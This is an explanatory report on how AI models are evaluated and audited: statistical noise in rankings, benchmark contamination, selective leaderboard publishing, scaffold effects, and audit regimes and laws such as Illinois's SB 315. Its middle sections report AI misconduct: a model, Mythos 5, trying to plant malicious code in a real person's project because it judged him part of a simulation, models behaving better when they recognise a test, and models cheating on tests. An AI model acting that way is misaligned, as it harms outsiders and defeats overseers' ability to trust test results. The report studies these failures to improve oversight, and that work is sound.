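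The models' results are probably correlated, because models often failed the same question. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while there were very few failures on the other three. Evaluators can settle comparisons between models by publishing the scores for each group or the error bars on the differences.

A long ranking also contains some false differences. Eighteen models form 153 pairs. Even if all were equally reliable, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce about eight "significant" gaps. An office that compares two models it chose in advance is less likely to find a false difference than one that searches a leaderboard for the largest gap.

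### One public score or a profile by task

A single score appeals to buyers, most of whom will not read twelve metrics for each of 18 models. It also stops vendors from advertising whichever measure makes their model look best. Because it uses all the data, it is more precise than a score for one category. For example, Claude Fable 5.2's overall all-sixteen score is 73.7% ± 7.3 points, while its score for reasoning and language, based on only 18 groups, could be anywhere from 67% to 100%.

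Rabanser and colleagues offer such a score, the equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They also advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter most for their work and to change the weights where necessary. For example, an auditor might care whether an agent takes the same steps every time, while a team that writes advertising copy may not.

The argument for a profile of separate scores is that different buyers need different rankings. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.2 beats Gemini 4 Hydrogen overall, by 73.7% to 68.9%. Fable also leads on vision questions, by 62.4% to 47.9%, but Hydrogen leads on mathematical and rule-following questions, by 93.3% to 83.3%. For a buyer whose work consisted only of these two kinds of question, Hydrogen would be the better choice if mathematical and rule-following questions made up more than about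 59% of the work. The error bars on the separate scores are wide, so 59% is only a rough dividing line.

Rankings can differ even more between kinds of failure. Google's newest Gemini models cheat more than OpenAI's in Gray Swan's tests, but Faisal reports that the Gemini models are among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. An office whose agent opens emails from strangers might reasonably care most about that resistance.

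A single score is enough to rule out the worst models, but a buyer needs the results for each environment to choose among the rest. Anyone who wants a single score can still average the published results. Gray Swan releases its data for each model and environment for free, so a buyer can leave out the environments it will never use and work out its own ranking.

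## Why a test result may not hold in use

An office that buys an AI assistant because of its test score infers that a model that did well on the test's tasks will also do well on the office's. A test's validity is how well its result supports such a conclusion about real use. Error bars don't measure validity, because they don't account for the possibility that a model has already seen the answers or behaves differently during tests.

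### Test questions in the training data

Vendors train models on public text that may include the questions and answers of public tests, a problem researchers call contamination. A model that remembers an answer gets the question right without the skill the question is meant to measure. Suppose a model has the skill to solve 60% of a test's tasks and has memorised the answers to a random 20% of all the tasks. It will score 20% + 0.8 × 60%, or 68%, and rank above a better model that can solve 65% and has memorised nothing.

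SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, is a well-documented case. Each task comes from a real fault in public software, and the programmers' own fix is also public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, over 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. In one case Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number.

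Memory can matter most on badly written tasks. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tasks rejected any solution that didn't use a particular name the instructions never mentioned. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included the unmentioned name and the software release that had introduced it.

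This is good evidence that contamination happens, but it doesn't show how many points it added to any model's score. OpenAI stopped publishing its results on the test and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. Even a model that passed every sound task would need to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high. A model could pass some broken tasks because they accept incomplete solutions, and might pass others by guessing or remembering the missing requirement.

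The usual fix is to write new questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) checked whether this works by hiding part of each test item and asking models to fill it in, which is much easier for a model that has memorised the item. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed right far less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) keeps adding recently published text to its test, but notes that a recent date alone doesn't guarantee that models haven't seen the material, because new text often repeats old text.

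A private test is safer, but running it on a hosted model reveals the questions to the host. The office should check that its agreement with the vendor forbids training on the office's requests, and it should never send the marked answers.

### Choosing which scores to publish

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by votes. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests. On the site's scale, a model rated d points above another should win this share of their contests:

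1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some vendors privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released Llama 4. To see what such a vendor could gain, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site's operators. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

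The error bars on those two scores were about ±20 points, so their standard errors were about 10. If a vendor tests several equally good variants and their errors are independent, the best score will be too high by an average of about 0.6 standard errors with two variants, 1.5 with ten and 2 with 27. The best of Meta's 27 variants could therefore have scored about 20 points too high by luck alone, enough to make a model that wins half its contests appear to win 53%. Singh and colleagues found larger gains in a simulation, but they report them inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

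LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the researchers chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It calculates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also says that any vendor may test variants privately, under a policy it published in March 2024. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site.

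LMArena adds, correctly, that the error bars of the two identical copies overlapped. This doesn't answer the criticism, because the gap between the copies was luck, and a vendor that can choose to publish only the higher score benefits from that luck. Willison complained that the site's first reply skipped over this point.

If the variants differ, private testing helps a vendor find the one people like best, which the operator considers a benefit to users. But voters mostly judge answers by reading them, so the variant that wins the most votes may just be the most pleasant to read. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them.

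Vendors can also train for the test. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture in which 70% of the data came from the site, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. The site's operator objects that the related test uses 500 fixed questions scored by a language model, so the result may not hold for the site's own voters.

Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every variant's score and limit each vendor to testing three at a time. The operator instead plans that if a vendor tested more than ten variants at once, it will label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. New votes remove the luck from the winning variant's score because they weren't used to choose it, but they don't show how the discarded variants did.

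In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many model variants a vendor could have tested in secret without its published lead losing statistical significance. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so testing 27 of them creates only as much chance of a lucky high score as testing 5 to 19 independent models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, one third-place model's lead over the next model would not be statistically significant if the vendor had tried three or more variants. But of 394 such leads, 391 were too small to be statistically significant even if the vendor had tested nothing in secret.

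### Luck at the top of a ranking

Even when every vendor publishes everything, a ranking overstates how good its top model is, because that model probably got there partly by luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing new sets of tasks from the original ones and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leading models scored 79.2%, of which about 0.9 points was luck. The record on that test rose 13 times during 2025, 7 of them by less than 0.9 points. The researchers put 13 of the 173 models in the leading group.

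Xu and colleagues checked their correction by choosing a winner on half of a test's tasks and scoring it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73 points.

An office can get the same protection by setting aside some contracts for a final check. If it has 200 marked contracts, it can use 100 to choose the assistant with the best results and the other 100 to measure that assistant's failure rate. Choosing the best performer on the first 100 won't make the failure rate on the second 100 look too low.

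### Instructions, tools and software

A published score describes a model together with the instructions, tools and software the evaluators gave it. The research group Epoch AI found that four widely used testing programs all use different wording or sampling settings for the same science questions. When it varied these on one open-weight model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so that range could be due to chance.

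Agents depend much more on their surroundings. The software that runs an agent, called a scaffold, determines which tools it has and what instructions it receives. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In 2025, a typical new record on that test beat the previous one by 0.8 points. The vendor MiniMax reported a 23-point gap on a customer-service test between its own programming interface and the standard one.

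Some tests also use a second language model to play the customer or mark the answers, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of this model can noticeably change the score. Technical problems can also prevent some of a test's tasks from being run. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated two of its models, because it couldn't get the rest to work.

Running every model in the same scaffold makes the comparison fairer, but it can understate the ability of a model that works best with its vendor's own software. Testing each model in its vendor's product is closer to what buyers get, but then nobody can tell whether the model or the software produced the score. The office doesn't need to separate the two if it tests each assistant in the product it will use. It can use published scores to draw up a shortlist.

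### Equal scores, different models

Two models can get the same score on the same test and still behave differently in use. Suppose one model finds liability clauses by their meaning and another looks for the heading "Limitation of Liability". If every contract in the test has that heading, both models score 100%. In use, the second model will miss a liability clause that appears under "General Terms" instead.

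D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training data usually allows many different solutions that do equally well on an ordinary test, and chance details of training decide which one a model learns. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training and in the order of the data. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on some kinds of degraded image, such as pixelated ones. Medical models that graded eye scans equally well also performed differently from one another on scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

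A recent example is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to see whether they would attack people or projects unrelated to the task. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. But the reasons GPT-5.5 gave in its written reasoning for holding back were mostly practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. If the written reasoning reflects why the models held back, GPT-5.5 is more likely to attack where the obstacles are smaller.

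The same researchers found that a model's answers about an action can be a poor guide to whether it will take that action. In replays of a real incident, they gradually added evidence that the target was a real person. As the evidence grew, Claude Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was not allowed. It kept attacking just as often, even though it would have passed a questionnaire about harmful conduct.

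The best remedy is a stress test, which changes the conditions that an ordinary test holds constant. The news questions with false premises, described earlier, were a stress test, and they revealed differences between models that had looked nearly equal. The office could include contracts in its test that have unusual headings or clauses spread over several pages. However, a stress test only finds differences that somebody thought to look for.

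### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. During such a test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while the steering wheel stays still. When the software detected signs like these, it turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

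Researchers from West Virginia University had found the gap by fitting cars with portable measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. More laboratory tests would not have revealed it, because every one would have produced the same wrong result.

A language model can also react to signs of a test, such as an oddly convenient scenario or a website that behaves strangely, which is called test recognition. Volkswagen designed this behaviour into its cars, but a model can acquire it without anyone intending it. Models train on text that describes AI tests, and vendors reward them for good conduct in artificial scenarios that resemble tests. A model may learn to behave well in those scenarios without behaving equally well elsewhere. Investigators could find Volkswagen's rule in the cars' software, but a model's weights contain no such line of code, and even the vendor may not know about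 the behaviour.

A model that recognises a test can distort the result in either direction, whereas Volkswagen's software only made its cars look cleaner. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two cases. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated may do things it would not do to real people, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. A model that recognises that its own conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, which makes it look safer than it is.

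### Why newer Claude models are hard to judge

The incident that the institute replayed took place in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test with internet access, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person with no connection to the test. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The safeguards that normally restrict such behaviour were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described the person as part of the simulation, often for reasons the researchers considered plainly invalid.

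In the 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether a model stays within its intended limits) in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the drop came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

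Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of tests and attacks in a share m of the others, the test will show an attack rate of (1 − a) × m. Very different models can then produce the same 0.3%:

| Tests the model recognises | Attack rate when it doesn't recognise a test | Attack rate the test shows |
|---|---|---|
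| 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 99.5% | 60% | 0.3% |

The last row describes a model that is no better than Mythos 5 outside tests. It is an extreme case, because the model would have to recognise all but one test in 200. The middle row is easier to believe, and it would still mean a real improvement, from about 60% to 3%. But in that case, a buyer who relied on the published figure would underestimate the risk tenfold.

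Counting how often a model mentions being tested can miss cases, because a model can recognise a test without writing so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer model brought up testing less often unprompted but could still tell tests from real use. Anthropic has also looked for signs of recognition in its models' internal activity. By that measure, recognition shaped a significant choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how recognition changed what the model did.

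Researchers can try to measure that effect by suppressing the internal signal and rerunning the test. They can also make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real work. Checking a random sample of what a model does in ordinary use is the nearest equivalent of driving Volkswagen's cars on the road, but it finds harmful behaviour only after it has happened.

A bad result is usually more informative than a good one. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take misconduct seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. The July incident supports this advice, since Mythos 5 justified its actions as part of a simulation while attacking a real person.

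### The argument against testing before release

Some critics think that these repairs miss a deeper problem. In January 2025, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argued that no test can give regulators the assurance they need before a deep learning model is released. (Deep learning is the method behind all current language models.) Their argument has four premises:

1. To approve a product before sale, a regulator has to infer from the cases it tested how the product will behave in cases it didn't test.
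2. That inference requires a causal theory that links the two.
3. Nobody has such a theory for deep learning models.
4. Without one, nobody can choose test cases that represent future use.

Car safety and drug trials illustrate the second premise. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, where the forces are smaller. Drug researchers expect a patient's weight to affect how a dose works, so they can choose trial patients of suitable weights and apply the results to future patients like them.

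On the third premise, Stanovsky and colleagues point out that a deep learning model uses billions of learned numbers instead of a few known factors such as mass or weight. Proving mathematically how a model will behave is also difficult. Even checking that a language model will always begin a sentence with a capital letter belongs to a class of problems that no known method can solve efficiently in general.

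The fourth premise rests on a thought experiment about a talking toy. A regulator writes a set of test requests, some dangerous and some harmless, and the toy refuses exactly the dangerous ones. But every dangerous request in the set happens to contain the word "help". The toy may have learned only to refuse requests containing that word. If so, it would tell a child how to make a bomb if the child's request didn't include "help". Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that a benchmark of any size may not indicate how a model will behave in future.

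The third premise is largely right, because nobody can calculate a model's failure rate from its weights. The second is too strong. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without a settled theory of how it works, because trials showed that it works. Even for cars, theory covers less than the example suggests. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a crash test in 2012 that struck only the front corner of a car, and most of the first luxury cars it tested did poorly, although they had done well in the older frontal test.

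### What statistics can replace

Random sampling can support conclusions about untested cases without a causal theory. If a regulator draws 3,000 requests at random from those children actually make, and the toy handles all of them safely, the regulator can be 95% confident that the toy fails on fewer than 0.1% of such requests. This holds whether the toy understands danger or just reacts to the word "help", because the word appears in the sample only about as often as children use it. The test in the thought experiment was flawed because the regulator made up the requests.

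Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate a version of this reply and answer that vendors will keep adjusting their models until the models pass, fitting them to the quirks of the benchmark. This objection is strong against a benchmark that vendors can use repeatedly, but not against a fresh sample that they see only once.

Sampling covers only the kinds of request in the sample, so it offers little protection against someone who searches for the rare wording that makes the toy fail. It also can't guarantee a safe answer to any particular request. If children have a million exchanges a day with these toys, even a failure rate just under 0.1% could mean nearly 1,000 dangerous answers a day. A regulator could reasonably refuse to approve the toy on that evidence.

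Limits on use can narrow the gap between how a model is tested and how it is used. A regulator could approve the toy only for a fixed set of topics, so that its use would be more like the test. For high-risk uses, Stanovsky and colleagues want a person to oversee and answer for every decision a model suggests, however well it does on benchmarks. For low-risk uses, they propose warning labels like those on cigarettes.

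The researchers' high-risk rule ignores useful evidence because it treats a model that fails once in ten thousand tasks the same as one that fails once in ten. Human oversight also needs testing before anyone can rely on it, and the researchers worry that overseers will become a "rubber stamp".

Monitoring after release covers what sampling and limits cannot, including uses nobody foresaw. It also largely avoids the problem of models recognizing tests, because the model is doing real work. The office could pick 25 of each month's summaries at random and check them against the contracts. After a year without a failure, it would have 300 clean results, enough to put the failure rate below 1%, provided neither the model nor the mix of contracts had changed.

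## Independent audits of AI developers and their models

The office can learn how its assistant performs by checking its summaries, but not what the developer knows about the assistant. For example, some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update before its release, but users couldn't see this. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have found those doubts and told someone outside the company.

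An audit adds three things to a test: access to information that the public doesn't have, criteria set in advance, and a report to someone other than the developer. Much outside testing doesn't include such a report. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, describes outside assessors who mainly supply expertise or staff that a developer lacks. Their work may improve the model, but buyers learn nothing from it if only the developer gets the results.

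Audits of AI developers are new, and nearly all concern possible catastrophes or company procedures. They provide little information about how often a model makes errors such as leaving out a liability clause.

### What each kind of access can show

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside evaluators get the same access as an ordinary customer, sending requests and reading the answers. That access is enough to support a claim such as "the model omitted the liability clause from 12 of 3,000 randomly chosen contracts in March", but not to show that customers still got the same model in April or that no wording would get the model to help with a cyberattack.

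Some auditors also see the scores a model assigns to each possible next token. They can use these to check whether customers are getting the same model that was audited, or whether low scores indicate wrong answers. The scores can't rule out deliberate underperformance on a test, because they show which answers were likely but not what else the model could do.

An auditor with a model's weights can retrain the model, remove its refusals and study its internal activity. This can support the claim that the model failed at a dangerous task even without its safeguards and after extra training. But nobody can tell from the weights how often the model fails on contracts, or whether the company is using a more dangerous model internally.

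Documents and interviews with staff can provide evidence that a company did what it said it would, for example that managers followed the release rules for a particular model. They can't show that the model is reliable, because a company can follow every rule and still release a model that drops clauses.

Auditors usually read only a sample of the records. Suppose a company broke its release rules in 2 of its last 40 releases. An auditor who examines 10 releases at random has a 56% chance of missing both violations (30/40 × 29/39). If the company chooses the 10 releases, the auditor may have no chance of finding either violation.

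### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. The costs they give are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Example of a conclusion | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
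| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company carried out no secret training above an agreed size | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed limits on retraining, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

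At level 1, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for the most capable models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

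The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusions, not the quality of the model. A level 3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are poor.

An accurate audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company. A developer may run dozens of models, including unreleased ones with fewer safeguards than its public product. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased, so an audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions.

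The paper's proposal leaves out companies that only host other developers' models, and it deals mainly with models whose weights are secret. An office that uses an open-weight model through an outside host could not learn from such an audit whether the host compresses the model. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and these organisations would gain from a bigger market for audits.

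### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

A developer that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient firm, agree on a narrow scope, keep the findings private and hire a different firm the next year. It can therefore influence the outcome without asking for any changes to the report. Brundage and colleagues report that developers negotiate each evaluation contract separately, usually in confidence, and have considerable control over timing, scope and publication. Some developers have used outside evaluators without naming them.

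Evaluators also depend on developers for access to the next model, which gives them a reason to soften criticism even if nobody pays them. The pressure is greater for an organisation that earns its living from audits, since losing access would likely threaten its survival. In the discussion below *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter from Redwood Research, a safety research group, writes that losing the group's official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but would not threaten its existence.

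Financial auditing has had this problem for much longer. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the American energy company Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. Enron was hiding debts in partnerships, some of which its own finance chief ran. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting. After Enron complained about him, Andersen removed him from the work in early 2001. That November Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over several years, and a month later it was bankrupt.

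Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had staff working inside Enron's offices, so lack of access was not the main problem. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also required that a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, choose the auditor, though the company still pays. The same law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audits and can punish auditors.

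Limits on how much an auditor earns from one client are hard to apply to AI. In other fields, regulators and professional bodies start to worry when a single client provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. If a firm worked only for the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026, at least one would provide a sixth (about 17%) or more of its fees. The firm could stay under the limit by taking on other kinds of client, or regulators could set a higher limit.

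### Proposals to accredit, fund and assign auditors

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits, and fund them through fees from companies that opt in. Because developers would no longer choose their auditors, they could not shop for a lenient one or threaten to hire a different one.

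An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the case for independent audits. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% actually did. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues had auditors randomly assigned to some plants, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The results may also not carry over fully to AI, because smoke is easier to measure than the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon.

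Companies with the most to hide could decline to take part in the clearinghouse. The Federation also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, which could also affect a clearinghouse under direct government oversight.

Accrediting auditors helps only if there is agreement on what they should measure. In its criticism of a proposal for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. The proposal would have had CAISI, the government's testing centre, develop those methods later with the companies it measures. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) also found the work of checking AI systems fragmented and largely ad hoc.

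The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, favours outside assessment only if it is well designed. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a bad system could overlook the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but is too narrow to change much. The law covers only tools that play a large part in the hiring decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. When researchers later checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18.

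### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control at each company:

- controls on what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use;
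- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord mentions possible later laws but doesn't commit anyone to them.

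The board committee resembles the one that American law has required for financial audits since Enron, but the accord creates no equivalent of the oversight board that inspects financial auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a rigorous outsider and another the firm that helped design its controls, and both would have kept their promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules on who may carry them out, but the accord does leave these questions open. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

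### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois went further than the accord by making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of leading AI developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later. They apply to developers that build the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

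Each of these developers must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor then checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and recommends improvements, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Each developer writes its own framework, so a developer that promises little will find it easier to comply. The law also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

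The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. They would probably worry more about a critical audit report than about the fine.

### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two kinds of check, one of which is a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own framework. In the July 22 text, this audit would apply to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other.

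Developers with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years would also be assessed on whether their framework and safeguards are good enough. This would close the gap in audits like Illinois's, where a company can fully comply with a weak framework. Only organisations licensed by the Commerce Department could carry out the assessments. To get a licence, they would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit their methods for approval.

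An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. Unlike Andersen, it would therefore have a strong reason to report problems. But it might also report every conceivable problem to protect itself, leaving readers to work out which ones matter.

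The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. To count as catastrophic, an incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. There is no accepted way to estimate the chance of such an incident, so two licensed organisations could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

As of December 4, 2026, neither the FRONTIER Act nor its two main rivals had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of the act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The AI Kill Switch Act deals with stopping models, not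 auditing them.

### Government testing before release

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release under agreements with developers. Brundage and colleagues report that these tests have found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The public can benefit from these fixes without seeing the test results, but it can't use results it hasn't seen to choose between models.

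On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that sets up a framework for the government to examine the national security risks of advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reported that participation is voluntary. By September 9, the government had not published the framework. In a letter that day, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies urged Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process for giving the government early access. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't tell what the government tests for or what it does when a model fails.

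Independent auditors rarely verify AI developers' safety claims. Representative Trahan slightly overstated this in a statement quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary on the June order, which said "No independent auditors verify their safety claims." METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had already reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, a review that Brundage and colleagues count among the first level 1 audits.

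### Cost, secrecy and speed

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that Illinois requires to have one. The objection is stronger for small companies, since Brundage and colleagues expect that some startups might drop a product rather than pay for even the cheapest audit. Desai wants standards that smaller developers can afford.

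The need for secrecy is a more serious concern, because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and details of how a model fails can help attackers. Other industries let auditors see sensitive material on company premises or on monitored computers. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried software that hides the model from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer, though only on small systems that customers don't use.

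Developers may have good reason to redact parts of an audit report, but they can still publish the auditor's name, the scope and the conclusions. METR read an unredacted version of one Anthropic safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. Readers still had to trust METR, but they no longer had to rely on Anthropic alone to judge the redactions.

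Developers have had most success with the objection about speed. A draft of the June order called for 90 days of access before release, as Defense One reported in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump put off signing after the industry complained, and the final order cut the period to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Thirty days is enough for a short level 1 audit but not for a level 2 audit, which takes months.

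The developer may also replace a model before a slow audit of it is finished. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking more often the things that change faster. Auditors might review management once or twice a year, examine each major release when it comes out, and use automatic monitoring to detect changes in the model's behaviour. A conclusion would lapse when the facts it depended on changed. This answers much of the objection, though there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

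### What an ordinary user could learn

Even if the office could read every audit report on its three assistants, it would not learn which one drops the fewest liability clauses. An Illinois audit would cover whether each developer had followed its plan for avoiding catastrophes. A FRONTIER Act assessment would add an opinion on whether the safeguards were adequate. A government test might show that one model is unusually good at finding software flaws.

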